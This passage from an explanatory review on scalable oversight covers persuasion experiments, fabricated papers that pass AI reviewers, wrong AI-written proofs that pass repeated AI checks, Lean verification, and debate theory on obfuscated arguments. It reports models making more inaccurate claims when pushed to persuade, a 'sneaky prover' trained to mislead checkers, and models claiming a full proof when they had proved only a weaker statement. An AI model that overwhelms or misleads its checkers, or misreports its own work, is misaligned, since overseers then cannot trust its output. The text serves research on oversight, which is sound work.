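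Participants also moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong. On average, conversation multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. A person who started at 50% would move to about 82% if the answer was right and 69% if it was wrong.

Some of this resistance had little to do with judging arguments. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to arguing for the right answer. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or apparently luck. In the remaining 40, people had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together useful facts from them, or both. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model originally answered wrongly, so people overcame the error by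 questioning the model only about a fifth of the time.

Looking for contradictions works when a model's claims are inconsistent, but it would probably fail when the model's false claims are consistent with each other, whether the model is deceiving the user or is mistaken.

### Deferring when unsure

Bowman and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2022. In their experiment, people who talked to a model answered difficult questions more accurately than the model alone or people without its help. Participants said it helped to cross-examine the model and ask it for specific facts.

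Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found another possible reason. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

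Such a strategy can beat both parties without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and has to guess the rest, while the model is right on 75% of every kind of question. Working alone, the person scores

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%

Deferring to the model instead of guessing gives

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%

The person scores five points higher than the model without evaluating any arguments. All of the gain comes from questions that the person can answer and the model can't, and these become rarer as models improve. If the model were right on 99% of the questions, the same person would add only 0.2 points.

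The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, producing the same pattern. On QuALITY, where participants had only five minutes with a long story and could rarely know the answer already, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. That fits the explanation, but it also means deferring to the model probably can't account for the improvement on that task.

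### More claims, and more false ones

Political persuasion experiments are far larger, so they offer better evidence about what makes a model's arguments work. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model's effect is the difference in agreement between the people it tried to persuade and a control group.

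The researchers gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion among all the conditions they tested, and 75% among models that their developers had trained further.

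A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall when models gave more information. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about two to nine or more when the model was told to use facts.

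Training for persuasion had mixed effects. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. They then generated at least 12 versions of each chatbot reply and used the one with the highest predicted shift, a method called best-of-N selection. They also tried fine-tuning chatbots to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. They used both methods on open Llama models, and the table compares the results with the difference between two versions of GPT-4o.

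| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the replies predicted to persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The first row is the clearest evidence that selecting for persuasion reduces accuracy, since nothing else about the model changed, but the loss is small. The much larger loss in the last row is harder to interpret because OpenAI has not said how it trained the two versions of GPT-4o. They are probably about the same size, but the drop may have had nothing to do with persuasion.

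False claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, though, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Most likely, a model runs out of reliable evidence when it tries to offer more, and people respond to the amount of evidence.

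### Models held to human speed

A later study tested whether the amount of information explains why models persuade better than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than that.

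The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters coached on the model's methods (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

This supports the explanation based on quantity, but the limits that reduced the number of claims also left less room, in a 51-word reply, to explain a point or answer an objection. The coaching is a second, weaker test. Afterwards the debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation (a 54% increase) and became 1.0 point more persuasive, which was not statistically significant. At the earlier study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would have added only about half a point, too little for this experiment to detect.

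### Changing an opinion and passing a check

These political results are not false positive rates, because a question such as whether taxes should rise has no reference answer. A model that changes someone's mind about it has therefore not persuaded them to accept an answer known to be wrong. The model's supporting claims can be true or false, but the studies did not ask participants to check them.

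An average shift in opinion is also a poor measure of how many people change their verdict. If an argument makes readers ten points more confident that a solution is correct, a reader who goes from 45% to 55% now accepts it, but one who goes from 30% to 40% still rejects it. The effect on the false positive rate therefore depends on how many readers started close to 50%. Hackenburg and colleagues did count how many people changed sides in the 2026 study. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people.

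Arguments from a model make a checker less accurate if they increase acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones, so even seeing people change sides would not be enough to show this. An experiment can measure it only by having models argue for both right and wrong answers. Research on conspiracy theories comes closer, since many of those beliefs are plainly false. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which AI persuaded people to adopt such beliefs and another in which it persuaded people to reject them.

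The number of claims should still matter to a checker with limited time. Conversations in the 2025 study averaged nine minutes, which would leave about 22 seconds for each of 25 claims, including reading and replying. Recchia and colleagues' participants often failed to find an error in 20 minutes. A model that learned to win approval by adding claims could overwhelm a checker with so little time, even if no single claim were especially convincing.

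How much a wrong answer benefits from extra material depends on what the checker is looking for. One false statistic among 25 claims in a political conversation may not hurt the speaker, even if the listener notices it. But a single false step makes a mathematical proof invalid, so extra material helps only if it keeps the checker from finding that step.

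## Wrong proofs and unsound papers that pass review

Reviewers of research papers are just as short of time, but the texts are much longer and there is usually no gold label. Models now write some of these papers and review others. In one study, researchers induced deception by telling a model to fabricate its results. The mathematical mistakes in this section came from models that were trying to solve the problem. Unlike the sneaky prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained on school mathematics, these models were not deliberately trained to mislead. Ordinary training may still have rewarded proofs that only looked right, but the reports on these mistakes do not compare models before and after training, so we can't tell whether it did.

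### Fabricated papers and model reviewers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine learning papers without running any experiments. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) each read a paper once and scored it, and the paper passed if its average score reached a threshold. The researchers did not train GPT-5 against these reviewers or show it their comments.

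The researchers set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference that accepted about 32% of papers. With a threshold of 7, the models accepted a similar share of the real submissions. The lower threshold, 6.67, was the score at which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the conference. All the fake papers were unsound, and the false positive rate across six styles of fabrication ranged from 32% to 67% at the higher threshold and from 49% to 82% at the lower one. Even the least successful style met the higher threshold about as often as real submissions did.

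Depending on the style, at least one of the three reviewers questioned the integrity of 31% to 52% of the papers. Most of these warnings came from o3, which still gave an acceptable score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had questioned. The other two models sometimes did this at higher rates, but those rates are based on only a handful of papers. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a paper with such a warning not pass unless a senior reviewer overrides it.

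They also tried two defences on 50 real submissions and 50 fabricated papers. Each model either checked for fabrication as part of its review or did only that check. The table shows the share of papers flagged.

| Reviewer | Check within a review: fabricated, real | Check alone: fabricated, real |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82%, 45% | 98%, 84% |
| o4-mini | 0%, 8% | 64%, 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0%, 0% | 24%, 12% |

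o3 got the best result when it made the check as part of a review, but it still flagged nearly half the real papers. Adding the check to the review also raised the acceptance rate at the higher threshold from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues see this increase as a failure, but if the rate covers the whole set of papers, some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers.

These reviewers are old models by now, and they could not run code or search the literature. No people reviewed the papers, so the human false positive rate is unknown. More careful reading would have limits, because a paper's text can't prove that an experiment took place, and invented numbers may be consistent enough to contain no errors. Jiang and colleagues therefore also want conferences to check where results came from.

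Model reviewers of that generation missed honest mistakes too. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, again o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among those 91.

### Wrong proofs that experts accepted

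Experts sometimes accept wrong proofs, even though a proof should contain everything a reader needs to judge it, apart from the results it cites. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a set of questions that mathematicians had taken from their own research. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after expert feedback, the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct. It had also been confident about another attempt that turned out to be wrong.

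Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a more detailed picture of such errors. They used Hard2Verify, a collection of 200 solutions by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to difficult mathematical problems. Experts with PhD-level training had labelled every step. When Nie and colleagues went through the collection again, they found that 5 of the 42 solutions labelled as correct were wrong, and a human expert confirmed this. The errors were:

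- a circular argument that showed an event to be equivalent to itself
- an appeal to a theorem that does not exist, giving a probability of 1/2 where the official answer is about 1/3
- an upper bound that the solution silently treated as an exact value
- a false claim about how a rectangle can be divided
- a missing half of the proof, which takes up more than a page in the official solution.

The false claim about rectangles came up in a problem about an ant. Someone divides a large rectangle into smaller ones so that no three of them share a corner. At each move, the ant chooses a small rectangle and walks along one of its sides from corner to corner. The task is to prove that if the ant gets from the bottom left of the large rectangle to the top right, it must choose some rectangle at least twice.

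The solution starts from the claim that every cut runs all the way across, so the pieces are parallel strips. The reason given is that if a cut stopped partway, three rectangles would share a corner at that point. This is wrong when the top half of a square is one piece and a vertical cut divides the bottom half into two. The cut stops at the middle of the top piece's lower edge, where only the two bottom pieces have corners. The rest of the solution counts moves across strips, so it proves nothing about divisions like this one.

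A problem that asks for a proof already states the conclusion, so a wrong proof can still end with the right sentence, and the checker has to find the bad step. Wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, by contrast, usually end with a wrong number.

### Drafts that passed repeated AI checks

Mathematicians now often ask models to check proofs that other models have written. Nie and colleagues built a tool for this called OSVerify, which separates finding errors from judging them. One model splits a proof into halves and then quarters, and lists suspected errors in the whole proof and in each part. Another model judges separately whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. In the main tests, it judges each suspected error 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of those judgments confirm any one error.

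Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes drafts that had passed other AI checks before OSVerify found mistakes. Liu helped develop the tool, so these are probably among its more impressive successes. One draft was a proof of a conjecture that two constructions in representation theory, the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis, give the same result. GPT-6 Pro wrote it and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed this, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times without reporting a problem. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof again. Liu does not say what either error was.

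Another case concerns the Manin constant, a whole number associated with an elliptic curve. The conjecture that it equals 1 is more than 50 years old. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) reports that Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory, asked ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to prove the conjecture. The models reported success, but Chi, Liu and Nie noticed that the models had proved only a weaker statement, that the constant divides a certain other number. After further prompting, ChatGPT-6 Pro proved the full conjecture.

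Chi then ran 12 checks with Codex and Claude Opus 5.5, and all of them passed. But Liu reports that OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found a mistake in an early draft and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. The mistake was repairable, but none of the 12 checks had caught it.

Liu does explain a smaller mistake, in a proof by an agent called Rethlas about algebraic groups. Rethlas drafts a proof and has a separate agent referee it until the referee reports no errors or gaps. Rethlas must also quote the full statement of any outside theorem, so that the referee can check that the theorem applies. This proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Quoting it would have meant reproducing the book's text, so Rethlas instead cited a theorem from a free survey by two of the book's authors, but that version left out the part the proof used. The referee evidently missed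 the omission, though the proof was otherwise right.

### Why more checks of the same kind add little

Checks by the same model, or by similar models, tend to miss the same mistakes, so 12 passes from them are weaker evidence than 12 passes from independent checks. If each check independently had a 20% chance of finding a mistake, the chance that all 12 would miss it would be 0.8¹², or about 7%, and 12 passes would be good evidence.

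Nie and colleagues measured this by having the open model gpt-oss-120b judge each whole proof repeatedly, rejecting a proof if enough of the judgements were negative. They set that threshold so that no more than 5% of correct proofs were rejected. On problems from the Putnam competition, increasing the number of judgements per proof from 16 to 64 did not help, as the share of wrong proofs rejected went from 41.4% to 39.7%. Rejecting a proof if any one of 16 judgements was negative did not work either, because it rejected more than 10% of correct proofs on both the Putnam and First Proof problems.

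Looking for specific errors worked better. The table gives false positive rates under the same 5% limit. For the last column, the researchers also trained the model that judges suspected errors.

| Problems | 16 votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| First Proof | 64% | 42% | 38% |

The researchers used weak models to imitate checking work on problems that the checker could not reliably solve. They also set the voting thresholds on the same proofs they used to report results, which makes all the methods look more accurate than they are. When they set the threshold on separate Putnam solutions, untrained OSVerify accepted 13 of 58 wrong proofs (22%) and rejected 2 of 50 correct ones.

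False positives matter most when right proofs are rare. As before, write p for the share of proofs that are right, t for the share of right proofs accepted and f for the false positive rate. For every right proof that gets through, the number of accepted proofs an expert has to read is

1 + (1 − p)f / pt

If one proof in ten is right and the checker accepts 95% of the right ones, then on the First Proof figures most accepted proofs would be wrong with either voting or OSVerify. With voting, an expert would read about seven accepted proofs for each right one, and with OSVerify about five.

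Small error rates also add up in long arguments. Danus, another agent that Liu describes, builds a proof from many small results and has a verifier approve each one. In one project, its main theorem depended on 499 of these results. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 39%. Liu says that the verifier does occasionally approve wrong results. A mathematician had already proved this project's main theorem independently.

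*Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) presents a preliminary proof that came out of about four days of work with Codex. The paper treats a successful AI audit only as a reason to check further, and it asks readers to report errors.

### Eleven preprints and ten results

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. Liu reports that about half were unverified at the time. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

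Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints, which Liu identifies as part of this release, and it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision. Neither paper says how the team chose the eleven, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the other manuscripts. The papers also don't describe the individual mistakes, so it is hard to judge how convincing the faulty passages were. Since these mistakes were found, they provide little evidence about flaws that nobody can feasibly find.

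An audit from the previous month can seem to contradict this. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reviews of the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced on 1 August. It found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any principal result.

The two sources discuss different papers. The August results concern subjects such as sphere packing, non-sofic groups and the difficulty of lattice problems, while the eleven preprints include work on four-dimensional Kakeya sets and quantum geometric Langlands. The sources also use different standards for errors. A mistake that authors can repair without changing their main conclusion is not an error in a principal result, so both findings could be true of the same paper. All ten August results come with proofs in Lean, a language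 whose proofs a computer can check.

The audit assessed existing reviews and did not reconstruct the ten proofs. Each result had one to three reviews. Some reviews worked through constants and lemmas, while others focused on the exposition or general structure. The strongest outside support for the written work came later, when a researcher named Song proved a stronger theorem about the difficulty of lattice problems. OpenAI's result follows from that theorem if the two use the same definitions.

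One reviewer mistakenly objected that a condition in a proof about quantum games used the wrong probability. The manuscript used the probability that an event does not happen, written with a bar over the event's symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which changed the formula to the probability that the event does happen. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Checkers can therefore also produce convincing but wrong arguments, as the critics in debate training did when they attacked correct solutions.

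The audit's main reservation is about the written proof of a geometry theorem. Neither of the proof's two reviews confirmed an error, but one called for major revision because several steps were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the proof as incompletely checked rather than wrong. A Lean proof establishes that the theorem's formal statement is true, but it is still unclear whether the written argument is complete.

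### What a formal check settles

Lean has a small program, called the kernel, that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is proved. A model can't get a wrong proof past this check by wording it confidently, adding a plausible citation or hiding a gap.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the informal claim. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 when the usual answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem about Lean's natural numbers, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic. A formal statement can also be true but too weak. A Lean proof of the first result about the Manin constant would have been valid, but it would not have settled the conjecture.

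Checking a theorem's statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Liu says the proof came as a Lean formalisation, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. No referee could read that much, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means. The statement of an unfamiliar result can require far more care, because its meaning may depend on long chains of new definitions.

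A formal proof may also differ from the written proof published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It released a 166-page paper and a formal proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. The formal theorem is still proved, but the Lean proof does not confirm the paper's steps, so a mathematician who borrows one of them may be relying on something that no computer has checked.

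Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into a formal language is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a program guaranteed to translate every text faithfully, but a mathematician can still check a particular translation.

*Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) shows how researchers can work with these limits. The paper uses a result from an OpenAI manuscript and builds on the Lean proof instead of the written one. Claude Opus 5.5 did much of the formal work, while the author decided which axioms the proof could use and had a second, independent kernel check it. The author also compared the resulting list of number fields with other researchers' published data.

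Formal checking used to take too much work for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalising OpenAI's paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, about 800 hours a page, whereas OpenAI took 17 hours. The comparison is not quite fair, because many agents worked in parallel during those 17 hours, but the saving in human labour is enormous. This makes it realistic to demand a formal proof before accepting a mathematical result. Formal proof does not help with a fabricated experiment, because a proof checker like Lean can check what follows from a set of measurements but not whether anyone made them.

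## Obfuscated arguments, and what happens as the checker falls further behind

A proof checker checks every step, but most arguments people have to judge, such as those about whether a drug works or a plan is safe, can't be checked this way. For these, the debate proposal relies on an opponent to point out the false step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that the opponent may be unable to do so, because a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard for anyone to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

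### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. Judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong. In early versions, a dishonest debater could evade questions or change the meaning of a word partway through, so the researchers wrote rules to stop this. Each side had to divide its case into explicit claims, and the debate then moved to one disputed claim. If a debater seemed to have redefined a term, the opponent could question that debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

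The rules did not stop dishonest debaters from hiding errors in large arguments. The problems involved icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each case, the dishonest debater supported the wrong answer with a tree of smaller claims, and near the top it was unclear which half contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by checking every claim.

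A judge who distrusted every argument that long would distrust honest arguments too. The honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano published already had 20 to 30 claims, with much of the argument still to write. To side with the honest debater on a single claim at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

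In their strict sense, an argument is obfuscated if it meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A few false steps are enough to make it wrong, and the argument is too long for a simple search to find them.
- Neither debater knows where the false steps are.
- An honest debater with an equally long but correct argument can't convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

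The last condition makes these arguments dangerous. Whether the argument is right or wrong, the judge hears one debater say that it is sound and the other say that it has a flaw somewhere. If the judge could tell the two situations apart, an honest opponent would not need to find the flaw.

The physics debates suggest that people can write such arguments, but Barnes and Christiano did not report how often this happened and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. A physicist with enough time could presumably check every claim in a tree of this size. Even so, the problem has shaped later work on debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. They call obfuscated arguments the main way debate could fail to reach the answer that a complete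 examination of the argument would give.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which have to be true, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 20 in 1,000 chance, or 2%, of finding it. Finding nothing is therefore almost no evidence that the argument is sound. A judge who began with no view either way should now believe it with a probability of

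1 / (1 + 0.98) = 50.5%

To have an even chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 500 steps.

A debater can write such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. The debater can then split each claim in a similar way using new statements. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, and only one is false. In an ordinary debate, each statement also has to be relevant and sound like something an honest debater would say.

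The opponent can know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. For example, a test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If n is prime and a is not a multiple of n, dividing aⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime (its factors are 7 and 13). A refined form of this test works quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits, but no publicly known method can feasibly find the factors of a well-chosen number of that size.

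Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose a debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent runs the quick primality test and knows that one of these claims is false. But if it could reliably identify the range containing a factor, and keep narrowing that range in the same way, it could factor the number.

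Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge. The opponent can give a proof that the quick test works and explain that a mistake in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano saw no comparable difference between honest and dishonest arguments in the physics debates. An expert might feel that an argument is suspiciously messy, but that feeling comes from solving many problems and is hard to justify to someone who hasn't solved them.

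### Betting on probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, remove the need for an opponent to locate the flaw. They first published the method in 2025, and in July 2026 they corrected an error in its main theorem. One model, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A debate about a claim goes as follows:

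1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, then breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the larger claim. If it has moved in the direction the prover bet on, the prover wins the difference. If it has moved the other way, the prover loses the difference.
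5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the two models repeat the process from step 2.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and that verdict settles the last bet.

The prover also earns a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Consider the 1,000-step argument again and suppose, for simplicity, that a person directly judges whichever step the prover picks. The estimator says that exactly one step is false and that it could equally be any of them. Each step then has a 99.9% probability of being true, while the conclusion has a probability of zero. The prover can bet that 99.9% is too low for the step it picks. If it doesn't know which step is false, it wins 0.001 with a probability of 0.999 and loses 0.999 with a probability of 0.001, so its average gain is

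0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

Betting the other way also gains nothing on average. In the original form of debate, the opponent lost if neither side could find the flaw. Here the prover gets no reward in that case, even though the step the person judges is almost certainly true.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let d be the number of times the debate breaks a claim into smaller ones, and let ρ (rho) be a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors, with larger values meaning more sensitive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two limits on the prover's average reward:

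honest prover's reward ≥ 1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

any prover's reward ≤ (share of answers that are right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

The first limit holds for every estimator, provided the prover can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable enough. The second holds for the best estimator, and more computation makes the margin η smaller. Together, these limits mean that a prover has to answer nearly all questions correctly to get the highest reward.

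The second limit does not require stability, so an obfuscated argument can't earn a high average reward against a good enough estimator. The proof shows that such an estimator exists and needs moderate computation compared with the prover. But the proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so developers can't use that procedure in practice and would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator that works as well. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per round, so a real debate would have to split a claim into a few parts at a time rather than 1,000.

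### Why the argument has to be stable

Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and the estimator is dishonest. It can give the same probabilities as before, 99.9% for each step and zero for the conclusion. The honest prover picks a step, correctly bets that 99.9% is too low, and wins only 0.001, so the estimator is barely penalized for being completely wrong about the conclusion. A correct argument that depends on every step therefore looks nearly the same as an obfuscated one, and the method rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to err in this direction because it is safer.

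Arguments that meet their stability condition avoid this problem. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of changing from its true value, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. In the 1,000-step argument, making one randomly chosen step false gives each step a 0.1% chance of changing but is certain to change the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000.

A contrasting case is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit one-sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If the critic chooses that quarter at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of changing, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

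Breaking the argument into smaller stages doesn't help if every step still has to be true. With ρ claims at each of d levels, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ. For two claims at each of ten levels, that is again 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on a long series of imprecise human judgements all being right. This is sensible for scientific evidence, but a single error can make a program or a proof fail. They suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. Barnes and Christiano had been less optimistic, and believed that many important decisions can't rest on arguments short or robust enough to check. No one knows how many arguments about an AI system's safety would be stable.

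### A limit on any method of this kind

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of arguments. The opponent first calculates whether the argument is too sensitive, and if it is, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a smaller claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each claim matters. If the prover is wrong, the chosen claim has at least a 1 in ρ chance of being false. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

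In the drug example, the opponent would pick one of the supporting studies and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false claim. But if the prover says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single bad study could overturn the majority, so the opponent can reject the argument as too sensitive.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. To be right with probability 1 − e, whether the conclusion is true or false, a checker needs at least

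(1 − 2e) × ρᵈ

verdicts. For the 1,000-step argument and a checker that is right 90% of the time, that is 800 verdicts. The limit applies even if an honest opponent helps the checker and the whole argument is visible. It assumes that the steps are separate questions, so the answer to one does not settle another. It also leaves open whether some other way of using human judgement could do better.

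A similar limit applies when there is no opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a checker can question a single model and verify only a few human judgements, provided the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the judgements were wrong. They suggest making a task more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against one person's mistake, but an argument that depends on 1,000 different steps still fails if any one of them is wrong.

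### When the person checking makes mistakes

In these theorems, the human verdict is correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, allows for a person who sometimes makes mistakes when checking. In its main example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule written by a model has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping, then picks one at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records.

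If there are J requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability c, the chance that a faulty schedule passes n checks is at most

(1 − c/J)ⁿ

With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the chance of missing the flaw is still 83% after 20 checks. Getting it below 5% takes 332 checks, but the example allows only 20. More checks also make it more likely that a good schedule is rejected by mistake. If every mistaken check led to a rejection, a correct schedule's chance of surviving 332 checks would be 0.9³³², or practically zero.

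Breaking a review into small checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to make up for the extra chances of error. The paper assumes how reliable human checkers would be and doesn't test the method with them. But its arithmetic shows that someone doing many checks can miss a flaw even when each check is simple.

### Whether any experiment has produced one

The experiments on trained provers, human approval, model judges and debate produced wrong answers that got past a particular checker, but a better-equipped checker could usually catch them. These results fall short of the strict definition of an obfuscated argument.

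| Experiment | What could expose the errors |
|---|---|
| Provers trained against a small verifier | A stronger model reading the solution in portions |
| Models trained for human approval | The full story, or the complete set of tests |
| Models graded by a weaker model | Stronger models, or a person reading the output |
| Advocates arguing about a hidden story | An opponent quoting the missing passage |
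| Debaters trained on mathematics | Someone redoing the calculation |
| Faulty proofs that passed review | Experts, or a tool that looked for specific errors |

The table is biased because it can only include flaws that someone found. Gold labels offer a way around this, since they can establish that a conclusion is wrong even if nobody can say why. Researchers could collect long arguments for answers known to be wrong, tell an equally capable model that the answer is wrong, and ask it to locate the first false step. They would also have to tell the model the same thing about some correct arguments. If a judge found the model's objections equally convincing in both cases, the wrong arguments would come close to meeting the strict definition.

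None of the experiments in the table did this. Arcadia Alignment's random-walk problem, in which a mistaken objection got a wrong program rejected, looks similar, but a few lines of algebra can settle it.

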